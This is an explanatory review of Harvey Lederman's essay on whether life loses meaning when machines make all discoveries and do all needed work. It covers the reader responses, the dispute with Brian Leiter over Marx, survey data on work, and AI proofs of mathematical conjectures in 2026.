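# Harvey Lederman's "ChatGPT and the Meaning of Life": the essay's argument and the responses to it

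## How the essay came to be written, and the question it asks

In his personal essay *ChatGPT and the Meaning of Life* (2025), the philosopher Harvey Lederman asks whether human life would lose something irreplaceable if machines made all the discoveries and did all the necessary work. He concludes that such a world could be much better than ours overall, but he thinks that people who have built their lives around work, himself included, might reasonably grieve for what it would end.

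Lederman teaches at the University of Texas at Austin, where he moved from Princeton a few years before the essay came out. He is an analytic philosopher whose work is fairly mathematical, and he has also written about language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. He says that papers in his area often include proofs of small mathematical results that support a philosophical point, and that he already found the models "extremely useful" for this work. The essay starts from the "fits of dread" he has had, perhaps once a week, since OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, at the thought that someday everyone will lose their job. He asks whether this dread is a response to a real loss.

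### Publication and reach

Lederman first sent the essay to major magazines, without success. He then emailed it to Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist and friend at the same university, who writes the blog Shtetl-Optimized. The two also take part in a university programme on AI and human objectives. Aaronson offered him a guest post, and Lederman replied that this would be better than a national magazine because it would reach more of the relevant people. Aaronson (2025) posted the essay on 4 August.

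Eight months later, on 13 April 2026, the university's *Life & Letters* magazine printed the essay's opening under the same title. The text in Lederman (2026) was lightly copy-edited but not updated, so he still counts "two and a half years" of dread since ChatGPT. The excerpt ends as he walks in the Italian Alps looking for parallels to the loss he expects, and it links to Aaronson's blog for the rest. Unfortunately, a reader who stops there will have read his first arguments against the pessimists but almost nothing about the grief.

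The essay prompted a good discussion on Aaronson's blog and some attention on others. The blog page shows 127 responses. Lederman wrote 38 of them, answering most of his critics individually, and one is an automatic notice of a link from Leiter Reports, the philosopher Brian Leiter's blog. The other 88 came from everyone else, including Aaronson, and several people wrote many times. Since July 2024, Aaronson has published only a selection of the comments he receives. The thread is therefore a poor measure of how many people read the essay or what most of them thought.

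### The optimists and the pessimists

Lederman begins with two people who are building AI. Dario Amodei runs Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. In *Machines of Loving Grace*, an October 2024 essay on the good AI could do, he suggests that hunter-gatherers might have thought life meaningless without hunting, and might have seen our own well-fed society as "devoid of purpose". Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, makes a similar comparison in *The Gentle Singularity*, a blog post of 10 June 2025. He writes that a subsistence farmer from a thousand years ago would say many of us have fake jobs. He hopes the jobs of the far future will look just as fake to us, and has "no doubt" that the people doing them will find them important and satisfying.

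Lederman reports both men as saying that "there's nothing to fear", which overstates at least Amodei's view. Amodei calls the question of meaning and livelihood more difficult than the others in his essay, and says his answer is short because of "a lack of clear answers". He uses the hunters to illustrate how hard it is to judge a future society in advance. He has other reasons for hope. Most people are not the best in the world at anything and do not seem to mind, he himself enjoys swimming and video games, which have no economic value, and he thinks meaning comes mostly from human relationships. He worries more about how people will support themselves. Altman grants that whole classes of jobs will go, but expects people to find new things to do, partly because humans care what other humans do and care very little about machines. In October 2025, as Esther Shein (2025) reported for eWeek,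 he used the farmer comparison again, this time with a farmer of fifty years ago hearing about the internet.

The comparison gives some reason to distrust our sense that a very different way of life must be empty. But the farmer's descendants went on to do work that other people needed, in hospitals, power stations and schools. Lederman imagines a future in which people no longer need such work, and no society has been through that yet. The comparison also doesn't help with the hunters who lived to see hunting end, whose position most resembles his.

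Lederman names a mixed group of pessimists, of whom Bill Gates fits the essay best. He quotes Gates asking, of a peaceful world that had solved hunger and disease, "What purpose would humans have then?" Gates had expressed this worry by 2017, in a review of Yuval Noah Harari's book *Homo Deus*. In the review, part of which appears on Giving Compass, a website for donors, he wonders what we would do if whatever gives our lives meaning went away. By August 2026 he had proposed "Human Reserved" jobs, described in Axios' *Bill Gates wants to keep some jobs off-limits to AI* (2026). A society would leave these jobs to people even where machines could do them, much as it leaves land undeveloped in a nature reserve. His examples included childcare and jury service. He would not ban AI altogether in fields like education and health care, where a society might protect the profession but let its members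 use AI to do the work better.

Of Gates, Pope Leo XIV and Douglas Hofstadter, only Gates asks quite the question that Lederman goes on to answer. In an address of 10 May 2025, Leo XIV (2025) said he had taken his name mainly because Leo XIII had responded to the first great industrial revolution, and that AI now poses "new challenges for the defence of human dignity, justice and labour". Lederman reorders the words and changes "challenges" to "threats". The passage is about how people are treated during an industrial upheaval, not whether life still has a point once nobody has to work. Hofstadter, who wrote *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, has spoken of his terror at "an oncoming tsunami", but much of what frightens him is machines we could not understand, a fear that Lederman takes up late in the essay.

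### A world with no needed work

Lederman calls the world he imagines "post-instrumental". People there are "comparatively useless" and machines meet all our important needs, so no needed work remains, with no diseases left to cure or suffering to relieve. John Danaher and Nick Bostrom have each written a book about roughly this kind of future, and Lederman draws on both.

This is a stronger condition than mass unemployment. If everyone lost their job and many went hungry, a great deal of needed work would go undone. A post-instrumental world could still have plenty of jobs. Gates's reserved jobs could be among them, though where a machine would do as well, the worker would be meeting a need only because society had kept the machine out.

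The word "comparatively" matters too. Under what economists call comparative advantage, it can pay to employ someone who is worse at every task, as long as the better worker's time is scarce and more valuable elsewhere. Amodei expects this to keep people employed for some time, even a little past the point where AI can outperform them, but to fail in the long run, when AI has become cheap and good at nearly everything, which is the situation Lederman considers.

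Lederman asks two questions about this world. The first is whether it would contain less value than ours. He thinks everyone should agree that the end of needed work would be a loss, but he denies that it would be a loss on balance, one that nothing else could make up for. He calls the people who believe it would be "hardline pessimists". The second question is what it would be like to live through the change for someone whose idea of a good life came from work. The change could be painful for that person even if it were not a loss on balance, since a person can grieve for something while knowing that it is better gone.

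In the comments Lederman was more open about why he wanted the distinction. He told one reader that much of the hostility to the best case comes from "personal grief" rather than any good reason to expect life there to be worse, and another that the essay was meant as "a kind of therapy", which he intended partly for people who work in AI. He recalled that when an interviewer asked Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, what he planned to do after machines reach human-level intelligence, Sutskever said, more or less, that the machine might help him work that out. Lederman doubted that a man so devoted to his research would be happy to stop.

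Tracing the pessimists' view to their upbringing does not refute it, because a belief that began in grief may still be true. The question about value has to be argued separately.

### The best case, and objections to assuming it

All of this assumes that things go well, meaning that the machines do not kill us and everyone shares in what they produce. Lederman does not predict that outcome. He says he knows no more than the next person about where the technology is headed, and that his dread would be the same if human redundancy were two hundred years away instead of two.

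A commenter called CT found that pointless, dismissing it as "philosophizing of the most vacuous kind" until robots can replace the staff of nursing homes. Aaronson answered that AI was already replacing people in software engineering and translation, and that CT's standard would rule out discussing anything that had not happened yet. Lederman added that at best the thought would be wasted, though on an interesting problem, and at worst people would have some ideas ready for a very strange world. A commenter called bagel doubted that automation is ever complete, since people still knit, ride horses and buy candles. These examples show that people continue old activities after they stop needing them, as hardly anyone now needs a horse to get to work, and this is compatible with everything Lederman supposes. Lederman replied by asking whether bagel really thought the scenario impossible. If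 it is possible, one can ask what it would do to the value of our lives.

In the second comment on the page, a reader called Dave objected that AI might leave many people worrying about food, shelter and health care, with no time to worry about meaning. Lederman agreed completely. He said the distribution of the gains from AI was the more important problem, and he hoped that explaining the dread would help people turn to that problem.

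Mateus Araújo had once wanted to eliminate AI for fear that people would lose their agency, but he now called that "a luxury problem". He wrote that the owners of AI were cutting jobs while governments cut social security, and that the promised basic income had not come. In a later comment he argued that labour would stop being scarce but land, materials and energy would not, and that the owners would see no reason to pay taxes to support billions of people they had no use for. On this reasoning the best case undermines itself, because the development that ends the need for human work also ends the bargaining power that workers get from being needed. Lederman placed himself somewhere between Araújo and the more hopeful Aaronson. He thought some of the people building AI were sincerely concerned about the consequences and some were in it for the money, but many were caught up in the competition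 and the intellectual excitement.

Nilima Nigam loved the essay but raised a political objection. Humanity can already provide clean drinking water and reduce infant mortality, Nigam argued, but fails to do so for lack of political will, and governments that cannot properly tax multinational companies will not manage an upheaval on this scale. Lederman's definition requires that every need actually be met, and if Nigam is right, machines able to meet every need would not be enough to bring that about. Lederman did not dispute this. He called the problem much bigger than the one he had written about and said he had no good ideas for solving it.

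These replies are candid, and they limit what the essay can be used for. A judgment about the best case is not enough to decide whether to welcome automation as it is likely to happen, because that also depends on how probable the best case is and what the other cases look like. The commenter wb thought the likelier outcome was a basic income just large enough to prevent starvation, plus virtual-reality goggles, while most of the energy went to improving the machines. Lederman said only that he had not meant the good outcome was inevitable, and that this was not a world he would choose.

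Eric Anderson asked how the future Lederman describes could happen when we already struggle to power what we have, and where all the waste heat would go. Lederman answered that he was not addressing the engineering. When Jason Polak raised mining and habitat destruction as well, Lederman suggested that AI might speed up progress enough to overcome many such obstacles, but he offered no figures to support this hope. Physical limits would affect whether the post-instrumental world ever arrives, but they would not change his question about its value.

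Bill Benzon, who is writing a book on how to stay human in the age of AI, questioned a different premise: that intelligence scales up indefinitely, from worms through mammals to us and then far beyond. He wrote that arguments that machines will outsmart us rely on this premise, and pointed to Henry Farrell's account of language models as "cultural technologies". Lederman did not reply, but he could have answered that most of his argument doesn't require unlimited intelligence. Machines would make human work unnecessary if they did it better and more cheaply than people can, and they could do that even if their intelligence stopped somewhat above the human level. Benzon's doubt is a stronger objection to the fear, which Lederman shares with Hofstadter, of minds so far beyond ours that we could not follow what they were doing.

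Benzon also posted a longer reply, *Claude responds to Harvey Lederman's essay “ChatGPT and the Meaning of Life”* (2025), on his blog New Savanna on 30 August 2025. He had asked Anthropic's Claude to respond in terms of his own book in progress. Claude mainly argues that meaning comes from communities doing cultural work together, in a particular place and in response to real conditions, whereas Lederman looks to individual achievement and the making of a self. Its chief example is Benzon's imagined future for the Congolese city of Kisangani, where musicians build instruments from reclaimed materials and play with others across the world. Since Benzon set the terms, the reply is best read as an application of his views. Part of it does not address Lederman's post-instrumental world, because the work in Kisangani matters partly as a response to climate change. In that world machines would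 have dealt with climate change, leaving the music and the company of the other players.

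## If machines make the discoveries, what is left of intellectual work

Lederman first considers the loss of discovery, meaning being the first to find something out. He grew up in a house where scientists were heroes, and he came to think that making a discovery was one way for a life to go well. He loved the polar explorers Roald Amundsen and Robert Falcon Scott, but saw them as the last of their kind because there seemed to be nowhere left on the map to discover. Amundsen reached the South Pole in December 1911 with skis and dogsleds. Scott gave up on his motorised sleds, hauled his supplies by hand and arrived a month later, devastated to get there "without the reward of priority". He died on the way back. Amundsen later used motors too, and flew over the North Pole in an airship in 1926.

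Lederman thinks research may now be where polar exploration was then. He cites two winners of the Fields Medal, the highest honour in mathematics. Akshay Venkatesh has written that mechanising our thinking will change what we think mathematics is, and Terence Tao imagines machines proving thousands of theorems at once.

### The argument from discovery

In steps, the pessimist's argument is:

1. Making a worthwhile discovery is good in its own right, apart from anything that comes of it.
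2. Only one discoverer can be first. "A territory, once seen, can't be seen first again."
3. Machines will find everything worth finding before people do.
4. No human life will then contain this good, and nothing can bring it back.

Machines could leave people nothing important to discover by getting to every important result first. Mathematics has no end, so a person could still be the first to multiply two particular hundred-digit numbers, but nobody would care. People use up discoveries too, as Amundsen did when he beat Scott to the South Pole. But Amundsen's discovery was part of a human life and a machine's would not be, so the pessimist can argue that humankind, and not only the runner-up, loses something when a machine gets there first.

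Alex Fischer, a commenter who works on quantum computing and explores caves as a hobby, wrote that deep caves are the last unknown places that humans still go to map themselves. He said he might make caves his life's purpose if AI made him obsolete in physics, but added that better robots would end this kind of exploration too.

The last step of the argument is weaker than it looks. Other goods can make up for losing something that is good in itself. Lederman thinks this is true of work that meets other people's needs. He could have answered the pessimist by saying the same about discovery, but instead he denies that discovery is good in itself.

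### Fleming and the alien

Lederman says that if an alien turned out to have discovered penicillin thousands of years before Alexander Fleming, we wouldn't think Fleming's life was any worse for it. Fleming, unlike the alien, relieved a great deal of human suffering. Lederman concludes that a discovery matters for what it brings about, whether that is the discoverer's joy, the understanding itself, or the solution to a practical problem. The commenter bagel gave a similar real case, asking whether Copernicus was a bad scientist because Aristarchus had discussed a sun-centred system two millennia earlier.

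This argument is persuasive about priority, but the alien takes nothing from Fleming except being first. Fleming still does the searching, and patients still recover because of what he found. Someone in a post-instrumental world who looks up the answer does no searching and helps no one by finding it. A closer parallel would be a Fleming who reads in the newspaper that a machine has found penicillin and is already producing it. Patients would get the drug sooner, but it is much harder to say that Fleming's own life has lost nothing.

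Penicillin is also an awkward example because it saved millions of lives. If being first had some small value of its own, we would hardly notice it next to that. A theorem with no practical use would be a better test.

A commenter called Doug S. asked what would happen if an AI knew the value of BB(7) but refused to tell anyone until a human had worked it out. BB(7) is one of the "busy beaver" numbers, which give the longest time the simplest kind of computer program of a given size can run before it stops. Lederman doubted that this would add value. It seemed to him similar to doing a hard sudoku, which he thought quite different from research.

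That is hard to reconcile with the Fleming case. The person who worked out BB(7) would be in nearly the same position as Fleming, since another mind had found the answer first, kept quiet and left the human to do the whole search. If this doesn't diminish Fleming's achievement, it shouldn't diminish the mathematician's. The obvious difference is that Fleming's patients needed him, whereas the AI could have announced BB(7) at any time. So part of what Lederman values in research may be that other people need the result. Some of what people lose when machines make the discoveries would then be the chance to do needed work, and the Fleming case does not cover that loss.

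### Understanding what someone else has found

Lederman thinks some intellectual achievement would survive. His first example is from the Pali Canon, the early Buddhist scriptures, in which a person who sees with wisdom that all conditioned things are impermanent turns away from suffering. It makes no difference how many people have seen this before. A secular version is that some understanding is good in itself. He thinks understanding how penicillin works matters mostly for its uses, but understanding mathematics, or the nature of our existence, could be worth having even if a machine had it first. He reads Venkatesh as suggesting a similar future for mathematics, in which the point is human understanding, the artistry of a proof, or the special certainty it gives.

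Lederman thinks philosophy aims at the truth as much as physics does. He rejects the view, held by some people, that it is a way of life in which one examines oneself constantly and need not arrive at an answer. On that view philosophy might seem even safer, since a world without work would have room for a lot of it. But he thinks we would still need to weigh arguments for ourselves, even if machines came up with all the new ones. He doesn't say why, but his view of understanding suggests a reason. Someone who takes a machine's word for a conclusion may believe something true without understanding why it is true, and even if the machine explains the argument, the person still has to follow it.

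A commenter called SR was optimistic about this kind of future. SR had loved preparing for mathematics competitions at school, even though the problems had known solutions and other competitors were much better. SR imagined AI setting contests in advanced mathematics for adults, and perhaps an "Amish community for mathematicians" that ignored the proofs available outside. Lederman agreed that a future culture might enjoy problems this way, somewhat like a sport, but thought few researchers have such values now.

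A mathematician called John responded differently. He said that what inspires him about beautiful mathematics is largely that a human mind discovered it, and that many of his colleagues would agree. This is a claim about human discovery, though Lederman took it as support for the view that human understanding is the point of mathematics. It makes Lederman's consolation harder to accept because, if John is right about himself, he could understand a machine's proof perfectly and still miss the human discovery he used to love.

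Michael Frank Martin found stronger support in William Thurston, another Fields Medallist, who wrote in his essay *On Proof and Progress in Mathematics* that "what we are producing is human understanding". Thurston thought it a mistake to measure progress by counting theorems, and compared it to printing out the first 10,000 primes. Lederman loves the essay, but replied that most mathematicians would have to change how they see their work a good deal. In his experience being first matters to them "a LOT", though he admitted that he hadn't done a sociological study. A man who climbed Everest also told him that mountaineers disagree about many things but generally think it very special to do something first. Thurston's wording supports Lederman here, because Thurston urged mathematicians to open their eyes to their real values, which suggests he thought many had not.

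Other readers expected asking the questions to remain a human job. Mike, who had won a national mathematics olympiad, said he was good at answering hard questions but had no gift for asking them, and thought that real researchers, who do, would stay "invincible". Lederman saw no reason why asking should be distinctively human. He replied that people can already ask a model for a good open question, and that he had presumably learned which questions are worth asking during his doctorate, so a model could be trained similarly. An episode at Anthropic gives his reply some support. While working on a request about the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers, Claude found a new result that nobody had asked for. It offered to write the result up and recommended that a human number theorist check it. A person still set the original problem, so this is only a small step towards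 a machine that chooses its own problems.

### Lee Sedol and the chess players

None of this consoles Lederman much. His training taught him to produce knowledge, not merely to acquire it, and in the culture that formed him "the prize goes for priority". He sympathises with Lee Sedol, the Go champion who retired after losing to a Google program in 2016 and said that his "entire world was collapsing". The essay calls the program AlphaZero, which did not appear until the following year. It was AlphaGo, as the commenter Ayokunle Afuye correctly wrote.

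Lederman counters Sedol's example with chess, which is more popular than ever, decades after Garry Kasparov lost to IBM's Deep Blue. He adds that nobody he knows of gave up the high jump when aircraft were invented. He suspects that he and Sedol are "out of date models", and that people may come to value "the sport of understanding with our own brains".

The commenter Jason Polak doubted both comparisons. He thought computers had made the chess world championship duller by making it a matter of technical preparation, and that people had taken up variants such as Fischer Random for this reason. He also argued that we watch a high jump to see a person jump, but with intellectual creations we care about the finished product. Lederman answered that this was his point, because we might change what we value in intellectual creations. That is possible, but research would have to change more than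 chess did. Two people can always compete in a new game of chess, even if a computer would beat them both, whereas a theorem needs proving only once. Mathematicians could still compete to understand or explain it best, but they rarely earn their reputations that way at present.

### Mathematics in 2026

When he wrote the essay, Lederman had no idea how soon any of this would matter. In a comment that August, he bet that AlphaProof, Google DeepMind's theorem-proving system, or something like it could make a very significant contribution to a publishable mathematics paper within about two years, though he did not expect "a giant result". Something close to this happened the next month, when his host Aaronson described getting a key step of a proof from GPT-5 after correcting its mistakes over several rounds. In the same passage, quoted by the programmer Simon Willison (2025), Aaronson added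 that AI almost certainly could not yet write a whole research paper.

By August 2026, Aaronson (2026) was writing that an internal OpenAI model had solved ten more significant open problems. On 6 November, the startup Physical Superintelligence (PSI) announced in *A proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture* (2026) that it had used an unreleased Anthropic model to prove the conjecture, which is partly named after him.

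The conjecture is that if a low-degree polynomial in many yes-or-no variables always takes values between 0 and 1, and those values vary enough, then at least one variable must have a sizeable influence on it. Aaronson and Andris Ambainis posed this in 2009 because of what it implies for quantum computers. The chance that a quantum algorithm answers "yes" is a polynomial of this kind in the bits of its input. If the conjecture is true, an ordinary computer could work out the algorithm's likely answer by reading the most influential bit, then the next, and so on until hardly any variation was left. A quantum computer therefore could not answer yes-or-no questions about random data with dramatically fewer reads than an ordinary computer.

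In *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)*, Aaronson (2026) wrote that he was awestruck, and satisfied that the conjecture was true. He was disappointed that humans had not proved it first, which he thought they very likely would have done with some more years. He was also tired by the number of solutions and wondered when anyone would have time to digest them. He was "both proud and sorry" that some graduate students had built their whole research programmes around the problem.

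He is disappointed on behalf of humans in general that a machine found the proof first, since he says he is no longer an expert on his own conjecture. If the Fleming argument is right, he had no reason to be disappointed, because the conjecture is just as true and the proof just as worth understanding, whoever found it. Lederman could say of this disappointment what he says of his own dread, that the feeling is real but is poor evidence that something of value has been lost.

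The fatigue is about understanding, and the evidence on that is mixed. By 7 November four researchers at MIT and Stanford had written an explanation of the new proof. *Proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis Conjecture* (Blanc, Docter and colleagues, 2026) proves weaker numerical bounds than the original so that the main ideas are easier to see. It is a good example of what Thurston wanted mathematicians to value, and it had little to do with winning prizes, since the four did not intend to publish it in a journal or at a conference. They used Anthropic's public models to help, so even the explanation was not purely human work.

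On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof that was much harder to take in, a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. Riemann proposed the hypothesis in 1859. DeepTech's *青年数学家道心破碎，MIT数学系调研* (2026) reports that only a month before the proof, Tao had guessed that humans and AI would settle it together around 2050. The proof consists of 17 million lines of code in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. The next day the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it. Dozens of people had compiled the code, several independent programs had checked the proof, and the statement it proves matched one that experts had already vetted.

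KIberblick's *Lean-Community bestätigt den Riemann-Beweis* (2026) pointed out that nobody had yet understood the proof of the Riemann hypothesis. People now know that the hypothesis is true without knowing why. Lederman's consolation was that we could still understand what the machines discover, but for this proof that is so far only a hope. Harrison Dupré's *Anthropic Mathematician Claims He's Solved the Riemann Hypothesis Using Claude* (2026) reported that Alpöge himself felt "a loss of a principal guiding light", though he also believed it was the dawn of something far greater.

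Three days later Anthropic released a proof of another central conjecture, VP ≠ VNP, which concerns the limits of efficient algebraic computation. Aaronson (2026) recounts in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* that OpenAI released its own proof later the same day. The gap was a matter of hours, compared with the month by which Scott lost the race to the Pole. In his next post, *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, Aaronson (2026) mentioned a result about quantum proofs that Yupan Liu had obtained with some help from AI. In 2025 it would have been one of the year's best in its field, but now he "had to remind [himself] it had even happened". He thought it might take years to understand the machines' solutions, which would leave mathematicians plenty to do if they come to want that work.

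Many younger mathematicians were already unsure about staying in the field. Brandenberger, Mularczyk and Woodruff (2026), in *Early career researcher responses to AI in math*, surveyed graduate students and postdocs using multiple-choice and open questions. According to DeepTech, the survey began as a small questionnaire for their own department at MIT but spread to nearly 60 institutions and drew 268 anonymous replies. Nearly 70% said they had become less likely to stay in academic mathematics, and more than three quarters said the speed of AI was reducing their motivation. Radar Digital's *AI makes 70% of young mathematicians rethink career* (2026) adds that 76.3% expected it to be harder to get an academic job. About 17% were paying $200 a month for the top ChatGPT subscription.

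These numbers need some care because respondents chose to take part, and worried people may have been more likely to reply. Almost all of them answered before 6 October, when OpenAI released hundreds of new results, so the mood may since have got worse. The survey question, as reproduced in *AI Won't Kill Math But Empty Classrooms Will* (Romero, 2026), asks whether the probability of staying has changed, so the 70% would include someone whose chances fell from 90% to 80%. Romero's verdict that this is "what a dying field looks like" is therefore premature. The survey also can't distinguish losing a sense of purpose from fear of unemployment. It does fit Lederman's impression of what the profession rewards, since according to DeepTech people bought the subscriptions mainly because they feared falling behind in the race to publish.

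### Philosophy

Philosophy has had no such shock. *AI for Philosophy* (Strohmaier, 2026), a guest post on the philosophers' news site Daily Nous, says there is still no well-documented case of an AI system solving a philosophical problem. David Strohmaier, who works on AI and philosophy at Cambridge, finds the models' prose painful and says they tend to dwell on minor technical points. Interest was growing all the same, and he links to Daily Nous reports from September 2026 on a contest to test AI's philosophical writing and a study of its philosophical skills.

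Strohmaier nevertheless expects AI to drive a significant portion of philosophical research, and he welcomes this. His argument doesn't depend on future models being much smarter. Philosophical questions depend heavily on one another, so a problem in metaphysics may depend on a point about language or physics. AI agents can search all these debates at once, formalize published theories and look for thousands of counterexamples. More spending on computing lets the agents try more possibilities, so he thinks philosophy will become capital-intensive.

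Strohmaier names decision theory, formal epistemology and axiomatic metaphysics as among the most promising areas, because machines can check results there. These areas are uncomfortably close to Lederman's own philosophy, which uses small mathematical proofs. In other areas, Strohmaier expects AI to help establish which positions can reach a rational equilibrium, partly by exploring ways to combine the judgments that philosophers have already recorded. Machines would then be weighing arguments as well as finding them, and Lederman hoped that weighing them would be left to us. But machines would find it harder to settle these questions than mathematical ones. Lean can certify a proof that nobody has understood. No program can do the same for the claim that Fleming's life would have been just as good if the alien had made his discovery first, so anyone who wants to know whether that is true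 still has to think about the case.

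## If no one needs our work, what is lost and what remains

Lederman thinks Fleming's work mattered because it helped people, which he considers a different kind of good from being first. He defines service as work that meets others' "significant needs and wants" and calls it "clearly good in and of itself". In his view, a nurse who looks after her patients makes her own life better as well as theirs. The same is true of teachers, lawyers and bankers, as long as somebody needs what they do.

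Machines could end this good too. Lederman takes the idea from *R.U.R.*, the 1920 play in which Karel Čapek introduced the modern word "robot". The manager of a robot factory promises that within ten years nobody will be poor or have to do degrading labour. His engineer, Alquist, answers that "there was something good in service and something great in humility". Lederman agrees that something would be lost. People in a post-instrumental world could still cook for their friends, but nobody would go hungry if they didn't.

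Lederman feels "a lot of pull" towards the hardline pessimists' view that nothing else could make up for this loss, but he rejects it. He argues that most work is bad, that it is narcissistic to regret the end of other people's suffering, and that greater goods would remain.

### Bad jobs and good ones

Lederman uses two examples from 2021 to show how much people dislike their jobs. In May, Luo Huazhang, a 31-year-old former factory worker in Sichuan, published a post called "Lying Flat is Justice". He had looked for a job that would leave him some time to himself and couldn't find one, so he quit, cycled to Tibet and back, and then read philosophy and did as he pleased. The post appealed to overworked young people in China. The American forum r/antiwork, whose motto was "Unemployment for all, not only the rich!", became popular the same year. Lederman also quotes the philosopher John Danaher,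 who writes in *Automation and Utopia* that "work is bad for most people most of the time" and wants to hasten the day when nobody has to work.

Luo's factory presumably made things that people wanted, so by Lederman's definition he was doing service, but it wasn't worth what he gave up for it. His case is good evidence against the view that the value of service outweighs everything else, but we learn little from it about good work. Luo's freedom to cycle to Tibet doesn't make up for what a surgeon who loves operating would lose if no one needed her work. The forum is also uncertain evidence, because its members supported strikers at Kellogg's, and strikers usually want better jobs rather than an end to jobs.

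A survey can at least partly test Danaher's claim about most people. Julian Jacobs's *What is Work For?* (2026) reports a survey of 8,234 working-age adults in the United Kingdom, the United States, Denmark and India, in which 81% were satisfied with their jobs. More in Common polled them in June and July 2026, with support from Google DeepMind, where Jacobs works. Danaher could reply that people come to accept bad work, but most respondents evidently don't feel about their jobs as Luo felt about his.

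Jacobs then sorted 6,224 of the workers by what they rated as most important about work. A third put the work itself first, meaning a sense of purpose, the chance to learn, or contributing to society. Pay and benefits came first for 26%, the company of other people for 23% and status for 17%. The figure of one third may be a little high, because many people gave the top rating to several things and his rule for breaking ties favoured purpose over pay. It also covers more than people who care most about service, since only the question about contributing to society comes close to measuring that.

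He also asked workers whether they would quit in return for a guaranteed income, starting at 60% of their salary and rising to 120%. About three quarters would leave for their full salary or less. One in five refused even 120%, as did nearly one in four of those who valued work for itself. So many people who care about more than the money would still give up their jobs, which is roughly what we should expect if Lederman is right that work is a real good but not the most important one.

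However, anyone who accepted this offer would be leaving a job in a world that still had plenty of work that needed doing. Jacobs asked people how they would spend their time if they had the income but could no longer do their job. Of those who valued work for itself, 57% chose volunteering or caring for others. They would be replacing paid service with unpaid service, and neither would be available to them in a post-instrumental world.

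### Regretting the end of other people's needs

Lederman's second argument is his most heated. He calls the pessimists' laments "misplaced machismo" and asks what stranger narcissism there could be than "bemoaning the end of others' suffering, disease, and need" because you have lost your chance to be a hero.

Lederman is right that nobody should want a disease to continue just to give doctors something to do. But a doctor could be delighted that malaria was gone and still miss treating it, and Lederman accepts that the end of service would be some loss. His charge is more damaging to the hardline pessimist, who has to believe that people would lose more by not being needed than they would gain by having their needs met, which is very hard to believe in the case of malaria.

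The pessimist's view is easier to believe for milder needs. Nobody suffers terribly for lack of a piano teacher, so a pessimist could welcome the end of malaria and still hope that we go on needing each other for piano lessons. The pessimist needn't be thinking about himself, either. Parents who hope their children will grow up to be useful are not being narcissistic.

Lederman also suspects that he regrets the end of work because of how he was brought up, in what he calls the "post-industrial professional class". Jacobs gives some reason to doubt that this attachment is limited to one class. He found that 38% of professionals valued work mainly for itself, but so did 33% of craft workers, and the share barely changed with income. The Indian respondents were mostly urban graduates, because the survey was online, but he reports that his main patterns also hold in the three Western countries.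 People in all these jobs might still have learned to overvalue work, but they would have to have learned it from a much wider culture than Lederman's.

### The dispute over Marx

Lederman's other example of a pessimist is the young Karl Marx. As Lederman reads his 1844 notebooks, Marx thinks that we come to recognise other people in ourselves by producing what they need, and that doing so fully realises our human nature. On this view, if nobody needed anything from us, we could never fully realise that nature, and the end of needed work would be, "in a way", the end of humanity itself.

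Lederman asked Brian Leiter, who has written extensively about Marx, what he made of this. Leiter replied on 7 October 2025 in *On dreading the AI future*, a post on his blog, Leiter Reports. He thought Lederman had made the 1844 manuscripts sound too much like Hegel, with whom Marx broke decisively over the next two years. On Leiter's reading, human beings by nature need to be productive, but they want to make things for aesthetic or other reasons rather than because they must meet material needs. Marx called this "spontaneous activity", and it remained his ideal of freedom all his life. Leiter therefore thinks it would be fine if AI made work in the service of others unnecessary. He thinks the real question is who controls the technology. If people use it to free everyone from necessary labour, they will create the first humane society in history, but they could also use it to enrich the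 rich.

Lederman answered in the comments that he had meant a different text from the same year, Marx's notes on the economist James Mill, which he quoted at length. Marx asks us to imagine that we had "carried out production as human beings". In that case, he writes, I would have expressed my individuality in the thing I made. When you used it, I would have enjoyed knowing that I had "satisfied a human need by my work". You would have come to feel that I was a necessary part of you, and in all this I would have confirmed my "communal nature". Lederman granted that spontaneity matters here too, but he thought the second point made it reasonably clear that Marx had meeting needs in mind.

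Leiter replied that the view in these notes plays no significant role in Marx's later work. Lederman said he couldn't judge that, and asked whether Leiter still found his reading too Hegelian. Leiter finally agreed that the passage has Hegel's theory of property and labour "written all over it", but he did not find the view very plausible. He preferred what he takes to be Marx's early and late view, that work is free when we do it because we want to, not because we must meet material needs.

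Lederman's reading of Marx holds up well in this exchange, since Leiter's final objection is to Marx's view and no longer to Lederman's reading of it. If Leiter is right about the rest of Marx, the pessimists can no longer count Marx as their most famous supporter, which fits Lederman's conclusion.

But Leiter and Lederman are partly talking about different things. Leiter is concerned with whether the worker has to work, and Lederman with whether anyone needs the result. A rich doctor who treats refugees without pay is free in Leiter's sense, because she could stop whenever she liked, but her patients still need her. In a post-instrumental world she would still be free, but no patients would need her. Leiter's account of freedom doesn't settle whether that loss matters.

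### Projects that nobody needs

Lederman's third argument is that a world without needed work could be full of greater goods, which would "more than compensate" for the loss. These goods include love and friendship, art, journeys to Mars, projects and shaping one's own character. A pessimist can fairly point out that we already have some of these. Love, for example, can make up for the loss of work only if people would love more, or better, once they stopped working.

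Lederman takes the idea of artificial projects from the philosopher Bernard Suits, who defined playing a game as a "voluntary attempt to overcome unnecessary obstacles". Lederman dates the argument to 1976, but Suits's book *The Grasshopper* came out in 1978. He prefers "artificial projects" to Suits's "games" because they include things we wouldn't ordinarily call games, such as Scott's and Amundsen's journeys to the Pole. People already learn piano pieces and run marathons, though nobody needs them to. Orr Shalit, a reader who found the essay depressing, cheered himself up by walking a circular trail with his family. Such a walk was never useful as transport, and Lederman gladly counted it as an artificial project.

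Jason Polak called this "a rather sheltered view". He thought most people need objectives beyond games to find real meaning, and that academics who believed otherwise should spend more time with other people. Lederman replied that academics are, if anything, worse at living without such objectives, because they love their jobs so much. Lederman enjoys rock climbing without being particularly good at it.

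Another reader, Hyman Rosen, had been retired for over four years and was happy with films, video games and "low-key entertainment". But Alex K, whose father had recently been pushed out of engineering at 70, felt that he might as well die if he could never work. Jacobs found a similar division among workers. If they had the income without the job, 79% of those who cared most about pay would spend their time on leisure or travel, while most of those who cared about the work itself would look for someone to help. Polak is probably wrong about most people, but he seems to be right about a large minority.

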